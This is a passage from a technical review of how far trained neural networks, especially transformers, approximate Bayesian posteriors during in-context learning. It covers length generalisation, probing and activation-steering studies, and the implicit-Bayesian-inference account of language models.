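A network that sees only proportions can still match the posterior if all its training contexts have the same length $n$. The log-likelihood of a latent is then $n$ times its average log-likelihood per example, and the network can learn the factor $n$ as a constant. On a longer context of $n_{\text{test}}$ examples, it still multiplies the average by $n$. This amounts to raising the likelihood to a power below 1:

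$$p_\alpha(z \mid D) \propto p(z)\,p(D \mid z)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{n_{\text{test}}}$$

When a network gives each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does, statisticians call the result a fractional posterior. For example, such a network trained on ten flips with a uniform prior would treat 80 heads in 100 flips like 8 heads in 10. It would predict heads on the next flip with probability 9/12, or 0.75, instead of 81/102, or 0.79.

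Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, developed this account for transformers without positional encodings or a causal mask. In their task, the network estimates the average rate behind each count in a sequence. Each count has its own rate, drawn from an unknown distribution. They trained networks on a prior with only two candidate distributions, so that the exact answer could be computed, and compared the outputs with fractional posteriors for many values of $\alpha$. For each combination of training and test length, the best-matching $\alpha$ was close to $n/n_{\text{test}}$.

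The result is good evidence that such networks handle long contexts predictably. Their predictions can improve beyond the training length, but they use the additional data less efficiently than the full posterior. In theory, the upper bound on their regret shrinks roughly as $1/n$ rather than $1/n_{\text{test}}$. In experiments with a training length of 512, the regret kept falling on longer sequences, although it sometimes levelled off. The account does not cover decoder models with position embeddings, which can fail on long contexts for other reasons.

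*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) reports that in-context learning first matches the efficiency of a Bayes-optimal estimator, then falls well behind in long contexts. It concludes from an information-theoretic analysis that the decline is inherent to in-context learning. Efficiency can decline even if the network's predictions stay equally close to the baseline's. Suppose the baseline's regret after $t$ examples is $1/t$ bits and the network's is always 0.001 bits higher. After 10 examples, the network does as well as the baseline does after 9.9, but after 10,000 examples, it does only as well as the baseline does after 909.

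### Improbable data

A network can also depart from the posterior on contexts of ordinary length if the data are improbable. Müller and colleagues show this with their prior over steps that go up or down. They gave the network points on horizontal segments and made the data less probable by moving the segments further apart. The network stayed close to the posterior at first, but at lower probabilities it behaved roughly like a nearest-neighbour predictor, which repeats the output of the closest example.

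This fallback can improve accuracy. On the up-and-down data discussed earlier, copying the nearest example follows the curve better than the exact posterior's flattened prediction does, so a low error on such a curve is not evidence that the network has computed the posterior. The evidence for the fallback is a short series of plots for one prior, and other networks may not use it.

In theory, a context has a posterior only if it is in the support, meaning that its probability is positive. But training data can't distinguish contexts outside the support from extremely improbable ones inside it, because neither kind occurs. For the coin with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the probability of exactly 128 heads in 256 flips is about $8 \times 10^{-27}$, and Feder and Urbanke trained on 1.28 million sequences. After such a sequence, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a 0.50 probability of heads, which rises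 to 0.76 if one of the tails is changed to a head. A network would have to get this change right without seeing any examples of it.

Which contexts count as familiar to a network also depends on its architecture. If a network ignores order, training it on one context also trains it on every reordering, which is correct for exchangeable data. A network that uses only proportions also cannot distinguish a context from two copies of it, although it should. Müller and colleagues point out that support is precise only up to such invariances, and they leave a practical definition for future work.

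### Errors that differ between seeds and errors that do not

Where training doesn't constrain a network's prediction, the prediction can depend on the random seed. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small feed-forward networks on two points, with output 0 at $x = 0$ and output 1 at $x = 1$. All of them learned the two points, but their predictions in between varied widely.

Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the networks much more consistent. With this noise, every input has a positive density, and the correct log-odds of output 1 are $100(x - 0.5)$. The probability of output 1 rises from 0.50 at $x = 0.5$ to 0.99995 at $x = 0.6$. Fewer than one training input in a million crosses the midpoint, so the networks still had to extrapolate there, but over a much shorter distance.

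Comparing seeds also helps to locate an error. If $M_s$ is the prediction of the network with seed $s$ and $\bar M$ is the average over seeds, then

$$\operatorname{mean}_s (M_s - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2 = (\bar M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2 + \operatorname{mean}_s (M_s - \bar M)^2$$

The first term on the right is the error that the runs share, and the second is the scatter among their predictions. Averaging the predictions of several runs removes most of the scatter but none of the shared error.

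Müller and colleagues searched 108 combinations of network size and training settings. On sloped sines, the eight best networks all overestimated the height of the wave, and did so more on steeper slopes. They think the architecture is the likely cause. That is plausible, but the eight networks also shared a training prior under which such curves are very improbable. Testing a different architecture on the same prior would help distinguish these explanations.

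The same networks kept predicting a sloped sine in long contexts, where the exact posterior settles on one family. Length alone does not explain this, because the contexts had no more than the 100 examples allowed in training. For the sloped sine considered earlier, even the best sine in the prior is 37.5 nats worse than the true curve after 100 examples, so training offers almost no guidance on such curves. The counting failure may also contribute, because the posterior settles on a family as evidence adds up over examples, and a network that only averages has little information about whether it has seen ten examples or a hundred. Retraining with a start token would be a simple test of this explanation, but Müller and colleagues do not test it.

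### Architecture and depth

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* compares three architectures of similar size on a memory task. The context lists 16 cue-target pairs, and the network must then return the target for a given cue. A transformer reached 100% accuracy within 12 passes over the training data. Mamba, which compresses the context into a state of fixed size, reached 97.8% after 30 passes, and an LSTM reached 0.5%, near the chance level of 0.4%. The paper concludes that Mamba and LSTMs lack the mechanism for this kind of retrieval. This seems too strong for Mamba, since more training or a larger state might close the gap of 2.2 percentage points.

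In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) study the effect of depth separately from the amount of information a network can collect. In their simplified transformers, each layer averages a few numbers over the context and passes the averages on. They fix the total number of averages, $M$, and compare one layer that computes all $M$ at once with $M$ layers that compute one each.

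For linear regression with a normal prior, depth gives no advantage. The remaining uncertainty depends on which averages the network computes but not on their values, so using the values of earlier averages to choose later ones doesn't help. Trained networks with and without depth had about the same error.

Depth does help with a tree-shaped prior. Raj and Reddy used 256 regression vectors, the leaves of a binary tree with eight levels. Each vector has one non-zero weight per level, and the sign of that weight determines where the next one is. A deep network can measure the top weight, use its sign to find the next weight, and continue down the tree. A single layer can instead measure the sum of all the weights at each level, since only one is non-zero, but this sum also includes the noise from the other weights. Raj and Reddy estimate that noise hides the signs after about three levels with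 the single-layer method and after about six with the step-by-step search.

The trained deep networks had lower error than the best single-layer strategy Raj and Reddy could find. They also behaved as if searching step by step. When Raj and Reddy replaced a network's choices of what to measure with those from another context, the error rose most if the two paths separated near the top of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer.

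The deep networks still did worse than the step-by-step search they appeared to approximate. Doubling the context to 1,024 examples and adding feed-forward layers made no meaningful difference, and the averages over eight seeds showed the same shortfall. Raj and Reddy suggest that another architecture might do better. They do not report training beyond 40,000 steps, so undertraining could also explain the shortfall.

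## Looking for the posterior inside the network

A network can reproduce the posterior predictive distribution exactly without computing a posterior. For the coin with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so this difference is a sufficient statistic. A network could compute the difference and, without comparing the two biases, use a learned curve to map it to the probability that the next flip is heads, which is 0.50 for a difference of 0, 0.68 for 1, 0.76 for 2 and 0.79 for 3.

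In Feder and Urbanke's explanation of why their networks agree with the baseline, attention selects and accumulates the statistics, and the feed-forward layers learn the map from those statistics to the prediction. The prior determines this map.

For this coin, we might find the posterior in the network's activations (the numbers it holds at each position, which every layer updates) only because the network predicts accurately. The predicted probability of heads is $0.2 + 0.6w$, where $w$ is the posterior weight of the bias 0.8, so $w$ can be recovered from any accurate prediction. The same is true whenever the latents' output distributions are linearly independent, as they almost always are for three dice with six faces. The search is more informative when different posteriors give the same next prediction, or when the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect.

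### The test procedure

1. Run the network on many sequences and record its activations $a$ at each position.
2. Compute the exact posterior $b$ at the same positions.
3. On some of the sequences, fit a linear map $\hat b = Wa + c$, which researchers call a probe. Measure its $R^2$ on the others.
4. Repeat the fit with controls that should fail if the result is genuine.
5. Change the part of the activations that carries the posterior, and check whether the outputs change to what the altered posterior implies.

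The probe is usually linear because a more flexible one could compute the posterior itself. For example, a small neural network could learn to calculate it from the number of heads and tails.

A common control is to refit the probe on shuffled posteriors. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) permutes them across the training examples and tests the refitted probe on unshuffled data. This catches some mistakes in the evaluation, but a map fitted to random labels will nearly always fail on new data, whatever the activations contain. A stricter control is to probe a second network that processes the same text but whose training did not reward learning the latent. Any network that processes the tokens holds some information about the posterior, and this control measures how much.

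### Belief states in hidden Markov models

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applies most of this procedure to hidden Markov models. The transition and emission probabilities are the same in every sequence, so the network can learn them during training and has to infer only the current hidden state. The posterior over that state is called the belief state.

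Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced the fractal closely. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. However, for Mess3 the next-symbol probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs, so a network that represented only those probabilities could produce a similar picture.

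The second process separates beliefs from next-symbol predictions. It repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where a group of three begins has to remember the first bit to predict the third, even though the first bit doesn't help predict the second. The process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between beliefs accounted for the distances in the network's representation with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

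This is good evidence that the network keeps information it will need only later, but weaker evidence about geometry. No single layer, including the final one, contained the pattern. It appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers. If the joined activations form 36 compact clusters in general position, a linear map can send them to any 36 points, so the fit may show only that the network distinguishes the beliefs. Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task without a linear representation of the beliefs, and they acknowledge that they did not directly test whether their networks perform Bayesian updating.

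### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention combines all earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what attention can do instead. It can start from the prior and add a separate correction for each earlier symbol:

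$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\right]$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$.

For the two-bias coin, a single head raises the probability of the bias 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Adding this correction for each of two heads gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is not a valid probability, whereas the exact posterior is 0.94. But the total correction is 0.3 times the excess of heads over tails, which is a sufficient statistic, so a later layer can convert it into the exact posterior.

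Piotrowski and colleagues found this division between attention and the feed-forward layer in transformers trained on Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the added corrections and differed from the true beliefs. After the feed-forward layer, the fractal matched the beliefs. The theory also predicted how attention should fall with distance. With the settings they plotted, the weight on a symbol should be multiplied by 0.55 for each step back, and the measured weights followed this closely. The network therefore approximates the posterior without applying Bayes' rule symbol by symbol.

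When there are several independent latents, a network can save space by storing a separate belief about each. Three latents with three values each have 27 joint values, so a joint posterior needs 26 numbers, but three separate posteriors need only 6. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that networks will use the compact form, with each belief in its own orthogonal subspace. This form loses no information as long as the latents remain independent given the context.

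### A latent planted in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) applied the test to text closer to natural language. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents with Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, while shifting its activations at each token along one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Each token depended only on the visible text and the active direction, so Jerpelea could run Gemma with each direction to get the eight likelihoods and compute the exact posterior from them.

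Jerpelea trained a student network on this text, and a linear probe of its activations recovered the posterior with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's top choice was the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact posterior. A control student, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, which both students had learned to do, and only about 0.08 can come from having learned the ring. The two students were indistinguishable before the first change of direction in a document, when the ring is irrelevant.

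The first student's activations give better evidence that it learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction and looked for a plane in which the eight averages formed a circle. Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, because activations just after a switch could still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and this alone could produce a ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted best and explained 38% of the variation between the averages. For the control student, the true order did not stand out from the others.

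### Task vectors as posterior weights

Yan and colleagues studied latents that stay fixed for the whole sequence, using the dice, regression, Markov-chain and bracket tasks described earlier. In the main experiments on the first three, they trained each transformer on only three latents. For each latent $k$, they averaged the activations late in the context, when the posterior is nearly certain, and subtracted the average over all latents. The result is a task vector $\theta_k$. They then tested whether the activations at any position $t$ have the form

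$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average for that position, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and the coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. If the network represents the posterior this way, $\beta_{t,k}$ should equal the posterior weight of latent $k$.

In all three tasks, the coefficients followed the exact posterior closely as the context grew. The next table gives the results for Markov chains at a middle layer, with random vectors of the same length as a control.

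| Measure | Task vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained by the mixture | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| $R^2$ of the posterior predicted from the coefficients | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Positions where the coefficients and posterior favour the same latent | 100% | 72% |
| Average Hellinger distance between coefficients and posterior | 0.11 | 0.61 |

The random vectors explain 58% of the variation because the formula also includes the current token, so the second row is more convincing. The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A posterior of 0.80 and 0.20 and coefficients of 0.66 and 0.34, for example, are 0.11 apart, so the match is close but not exact. Yan and colleagues recovered almost the same vectors without using the task labels by clustering the activations after accounting for the current token.

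For dice and Markov chains, the output probabilities determine the posterior over three latents, so some agreement is unsurprising in an accurate network. In regression, the network outputs a single number, which cannot determine two free posterior weights. Agreement is therefore more informative in regression, although Yan and colleagues show it only as a plot.

This result is also limited to the middle layers. For Markov chains, the mixture explained only 60% and 52% of the variation in the last two layers. Yan and colleagues traced the decline to activations that encode the next-token prediction and increasingly replace the separate representation of the latent.

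### Changing the posterior by hand

A probe can find information that the rest of the network never uses. To check whether the network used the task vector, Yan and colleagues replaced that part of the activations with a randomly chosen mixture and compared the output with the Bayesian prediction for that mixture. The average KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

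Several controls make this result more convincing. For Markov chains, steering with random vectors left the divergence at 0.22. Swapping two task vectors, which keeps the activations in the same plane, left it at 0.14, so the network depends on which vector stands for which latent. Steering towards only the most probable latent in each mixture gave 0.09, which is about four fifths of the improvement. The remaining fifth is the evidence that the network uses a mixture.

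The intervention shows that later layers use these coefficients roughly as posterior weights, which no probe could establish. It does not show how the earlier layers calculated them. Those layers might apply Bayes' rule or use a learned curve like the one for the coin. An artificial mixture may also put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, which could explain some of the remaining error.

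### A separate subspace for unseen tasks

Three task vectors span a plane, but a six-sided die has five free probabilities, so positions in that plane cannot accurately represent every unfamiliar die. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. To study it, they gave three latents 90% of the prior and divided the rest among up to 1,024 rarer ones. With more rare latents, the networks predicted unseen tasks better, and their activations on those tasks moved out of the plane until they were almost orthogonal to it.

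A random direction in 128 dimensions has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in any given plane, so near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues therefore also interfered with each part of the activations. The table shows how much of the usual improvement from context each intervention removed.

| Task | Task-vector plane: frequent tasks | Task-vector plane: unseen tasks | Other subspace: frequent tasks | Other subspace: unseen tasks |
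|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100% means that the network did worse than with no context. Intervening on random subspaces of the same size as the second one caused a loss of only 2% to 3% on unseen tasks, so the separation is clear. But Yan and colleagues searched for the second subspace only among directions orthogonal to the task vectors, so its orthogonality is partly built in. They also subtracted more than the whole component in that subspace, which reverses the component rather than removing it.

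### Where the picture fails

In the bracket task, the latent is a balanced string that appears one bracket at a time among random tokens. The activations depend on how much of the string has appeared, so they do not settle on one vector per string, as the definition of a task vector requires. This failure seems to require dependence of unlimited length, because the task-vector description still held for Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on the last ten.

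The network also kept more information than it needed. After seven brackets there are 35 possible prefixes, but the number of opening brackets minus closing ones can take only four values. If all strings are equally likely, this difference and the position are enough to predict every later bracket. Yet the difference explained only 16% to 42% of the variation in activations, while the full prefix explained about 97%. A network can therefore predict well without compressing the context to the smallest sufficient statistic.

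Another figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with this. Yan and colleagues report that at some brackets, nearly all the variation remains after accounting for the string and the last three brackets. But at a given bracket, the string determines the full opening, so at most about 3% of it should remain.

### What the attention study measured

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* makes broader claims about mechanism. It tests networks on the random mappings and hidden Markov models described earlier, which have too many possible latents to memorise. Its main measure is the average difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of the exact posterior.

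| Architecture | Random mappings (bits) | Hidden Markov models (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The paper explains the pattern by dividing inference into three operations. Mappings require only accumulating evidence, because the set of used outputs is a sufficient statistic. Hidden Markov models also require moving the belief forward as the state changes, and the earlier cue-and-target memory task requires retrieving information by content. On this account, transformers can do all three, Mamba the first two, and LSTMs only the first.

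The ranking on hidden Markov models is tentative because error evidently depends heavily on the models' settings. A transformer almost the same size as the one in the table, but with settings chosen for the task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller. Better settings might also help the LSTM. On sequences two and a half times as long as those in training, the tuned transformer's error rose to 0.029 bits.

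Matching entropies do not guarantee matching predictions. For example, a predictor that assigns heads a probability of 0.32 when the true probability is 0.68 has exactly the right entropy. The paper therefore also reports the KL divergence of $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ nats mentioned earlier and an average total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event) of 0.018. These figures are incompatible, because by Pinsker's inequality a divergence that small implies an average distance of at most 0.0074. A distance of 0.018 would still be a close match, so the error does not undermine the main finding.

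The evidence for the claims about mechanism is weaker. The paper proposes that the first layer sets up nearly orthogonal directions for the hypotheses, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses, and the last layers refine the probabilities. To support the first stage, it reports that the attention keys in the mapping network have an average absolute cosine of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But independent random directions in 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, so the keys are only slightly closer to orthogonal than random directions would be. For hidden Markov models, the network's average is 0.061, which is higher than the 0.050 expected for random directions in its 256 dimensions.

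For the last stage, the paper shows that attention outputs in the mapping task lie along a curve ordered by posterior entropy. When inputs do not repeat, this entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so the curve could equally reflect position in the sequence. Removing any layer increased the error more than tenfold, so every layer matters, but this result does not show what each one computes.

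A transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 symbols but 0.56 bits at 30, compared with 0.0125 bits for the full network. Attention in the late layers therefore seems to matter for continuing the inference on sequences longer than those in training.

The Mamba results also show why a poor probe fit is hard to interpret. A linear probe of the final layer explained only 40% of the variation in posterior entropy, although the network's predictions had nearly the right entropy. Entropy is a nonlinear function of the posterior, so the layer may have contained the information in a form that a linear probe could not recover.

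### Circuits for memorising and generalising

Gibson and colleagues went furthest in identifying the computation itself. They trained two-layer transformers on pools of Markov chains with ten symbols. To find out which connections mattered, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed.

Networks that matched the generalising predictor used an induction head, a circuit of two attention layers. The first layer copies each symbol into the position after it. The second layer attends to positions where the copied symbol matches the current one and averages the symbols there. In the context A B A C A B A, the symbols that followed A are B, C and B, so the circuit predicts B with probability 2/3. It computes this directly from transition frequencies, without a posterior over a list of chains.

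Networks that matched the memorising predictor used a different circuit. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second attention layer averages the codes over the context, and the last feed-forward layer combines this average with the current symbol to make the prediction:

$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(\varphi, s_n)$$

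where $\lambda$ is the code for a pair and $\psi$ is the learned map to a prediction. An exact posterior has the same structure, because the log-likelihood of each chain is a sum over pairs of neighbouring symbols. If the code for a pair listed its log-probability under every chain in the pool, the average multiplied by $n$ would give all the log-likelihoods. The code has to be nonlinear, since averaging linear codes would preserve only the frequencies of single symbols.

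Gibson and colleagues tested the circuit by taking the average $\varphi$ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it into a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the first chain's transition probabilities. This test avoids the artificial mixtures of Yan and colleagues because the inserted activations came from a real sequence, but it mainly shows that $\varphi$ identifies the chain. The evidence that $\varphi$ also represents partial uncertainty comes from linear probes, which suggest that it encodes the posterior over chains rather than the transition frequencies.

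The circuits also help explain the two thresholds described earlier, which Gibson and colleagues estimate at about 94 and 7,000 chains. The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Slowing the induction head's growth roughly doubled it, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the chain's identity raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the last feed-forward layer can decode. In a simplified model, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut this threshold by a factor of ten, while changing the encoder's depth had almost no effect.

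Yan and colleagues attribute a similar transition to the amount of data per latent. Widening their networks from 32 to 512 dimensions only delayed the transition, but when they held the amount of data for each rare latent constant, it disappeared over the range they could test. The experiments use different priors and different measures of the transition, so both explanations may be right.

The averaging circuit can also generalise. The simplified model, which cannot form an induction head, learned the generalising predictor when trained on very many chains, as long as $\varphi$ had roughly 100 dimensions, one for each transition probability. The full transformer also reached all four of its usual strategies when Gibson and colleagues forced its second attention layer to average uniformly and gave it enough dimensions. Two networks could therefore match the generalising predictor equally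 well with different circuits, and comparing their predictions with the baseline would not reveal which circuit each network used.

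## The argument that language models infer latents from a prompt

In the experiments so far, researchers specified the process that generated the training data, which nobody has done for a language model. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known argument that language models infer latents anyway. In its example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

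### From documents to prompts

The argument has four steps:

1. Each training document has a hidden concept that lasts throughout the text. In short biographies, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality.
2. The next token depends on the concept, so predicting it well requires inferring the concept from the text so far. With enough data and capacity, the model's predictions match the posterior predictive distribution.
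3. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the same inference applies to them.
4. As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the shared concept, and the model completes the last example accordingly.

On this account, the examples do not teach the model a new task. They indicate which concept from training applies.

The third step is the difficult one, because prompts do not look like documents. After "German", a biography would continue with an occupation, but the prompt jumps to another name. Such jumps are improbable in the training text and could in principle favour the wrong concept.

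Xie and colleagues study this problem for documents generated by hidden Markov models, where the concept $\theta$ sets the transition probabilities. For a prompt with $n$ examples and the right concept $\theta^*$, they define

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

The posterior odds of $\theta$ against $\theta^*$ are the prior odds multiplied by $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n(\theta)$ approaches a negative number, the odds of the wrong concept shrink exponentially and the prior eventually stops mattering. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if, for every wrong concept,

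$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence against $\theta$ from the $k$ tokens of one example. The right side is an upper limit on how much the unnatural start of each example and the delimiter before it can mislead the inference. Suppose each token provides 0.5 nats and the error terms add up to 3 nats. A five-token example provides only 2.5 nats, so the condition fails. A ten-token example provides 5 nats, which leaves at least 2 nats per example in the long run. Five ten-token examples would multiply the odds of the right concept by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

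Both input and output tokens count as evidence, so longer examples should help. If some wrong concepts fail the condition, their predictions must be fairly similar to those of the right concept, and under further assumptions the bound on the extra error falls roughly as $1/k$. The main theorem covers only the model's top answer in the limit of infinitely many examples, and it requires the prior to include the right concept.

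### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic dataset called GINC, a mixture of five equally likely hidden Markov models. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the property changes according to a transition matrix. This matrix is the concept. The training data consisted of 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each. The prompts had up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens, and the correct answer was the most probable next token under the prompt's concept.

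The next table gives results averaged over five training runs, with 95% intervals, for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

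Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept or when their transitions were random. It also failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data, as one would expect from the theory.

Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models can improve at in-context learning without improving their training loss. Their comparison of 12-layer and 16-layer models is weak evidence for this, because the intervals overlap and the order reverses with a vocabulary of 150 tokens. The LSTM shows more clearly that loss on documents does not determine accuracy on prompts, probably because prompts are so unlikely to occur as documents that errors on them add almost nothing to the training loss.

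Xie and colleagues report accuracy against an answer computed with the right concept, so their experiment does not measure a Bayes gap. Some of the networks' errors could be ones that the exact baseline would also make. With five concepts and 100 hidden states, that baseline could be computed by running the forward algorithm once per concept.

The effect of example order is hard to interpret for the same reason. Rearranging four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) treats order effects as departures from the Bayesian ideal, assuming the examples are exchangeable. They are not quite exchangeable in GINC, because entities tend to persist across delimiters in the training documents, so the exact posterior can also depend on the order.

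The theorem's condition also appears to be much stricter than necessary, because the networks learned from GINC examples that seem not to meet it. With 100 hidden states, $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is at least $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, and because entities rarely change, $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ is at least 8.8 nats. The condition therefore requires at least 13.4 nats of evidence per example, but by a rough calculation, a ten-token example provides at most about 7.

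### Bayesian model averaging

*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument from hidden Markov models to any process that draws a concept once and then generates examples that depend on it. If a model matches the training distribution exactly, its prediction is the posterior predictive distribution, so it performs Bayesian model averaging over the concepts. The result holds for any architecture because the model is perfect by assumption.

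The same assumption limits regret, the extra loss from not knowing the concept $z^*$. Averaged over $t$ examples, regret is at most $\log(1/p(z^*))/t$, which is the earlier limit for finite priors divided by $t$. With a million equally likely concepts, the limit is 1.4 nats per example after 10 examples and 0.14 after 100.

Zhang and colleagues also connect averaging with attention. If the concept is a linear map with a normal prior, the posterior mean combines earlier outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the new input, much as attention does. They prove that the two agree up to a constant factor as the number of examples goes to infinity, so the result doesn't cover short prompts, where the prior matters most.

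If the model is imperfectly trained, the limit on regret includes an extra term, the training error multiplied by a constant $\kappa$. The limit holds only if no prompt is more than $\kappa$ times as probable in use as in the training distribution. The mismatch that Xie and colleagues studied can make $\kappa$ very large. If each jump between examples is a thousand times as common in prompts as in training documents, five jumps require a $\kappa$ of $10^{15}$, which makes the guarantee useless.

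### How language-model training differs

Real language models depart from the theory in at least four ways. Most obviously, nobody has written down the prior. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such theories commonly assume the training data represent the latent tasks somewhat evenly. Otherwise the prior can outweigh the examples. A task a million times rarer than its rival starts 13.8 nats behind, so if each example favors it by 2 nats, it needs about seven examples to catch up. Differences of this size seem quite possible in web text, but nobody can measure them without a definition of a task.

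There is also no list of latents. A document has a topic, an author, a genre and a purpose, and each choice of latent gives a different posterior. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses the topic as the latent because word order makes text non-exchangeable at the level of syntax. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead uses whatever concepts the model learned in pretraining. This is more general, but a researcher must identify the concepts from the model itself before testing any claim about the posterior over them.

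Language models train on a fixed corpus, whereas theories usually assume independent draws from one process. Wakayama and Suzuki, for example, assume that each training prompt has a newly drawn function and that the examples within it are independent given that function. Web pages copy and answer each other, so they aren't independent. Müller and colleagues stress training on each text only once, which avoids repetition but doesn't help with rare concepts that may appear in only a few documents. The transformers trained on GINC made five passes over about 200 long documents per concept.

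Finally, developers train language models further on instructions and rewards. Training on instructions changes the distribution of texts, and with it the prior. This could bring a model closer to the theory if the new texts include prompts with examples, because such prompts would no longer be improbable. Reward training changes the objective as well. A common version maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Fan derives the known optimum,

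$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y \mid x)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

For the two-bias coin after heads, heads, tails, the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.68. If training gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess, the average reward is 0.68 for guessing heads and 0.32 for guessing tails. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model guesses heads with probability 0.99. The posterior still determines which guess is better, but the model's output probability is no longer the posterior predictive probability. Fan calls the optimum a generalised posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward in place of the likelihood. However, this is a distribution over outputs, and nothing about a posterior over latents follows from it.

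None of this refutes Xie and colleagues, who proved a result about a specified mixture. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that their theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

### Is the claim empty?

A critic might object that the claim is empty, because nearly any behaviour is Bayesian under some prior. Bowers and Davis raised this objection against Bayesian theories of the mind in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. They argue that researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many ways to fit the data that the theories become unfalsifiable.

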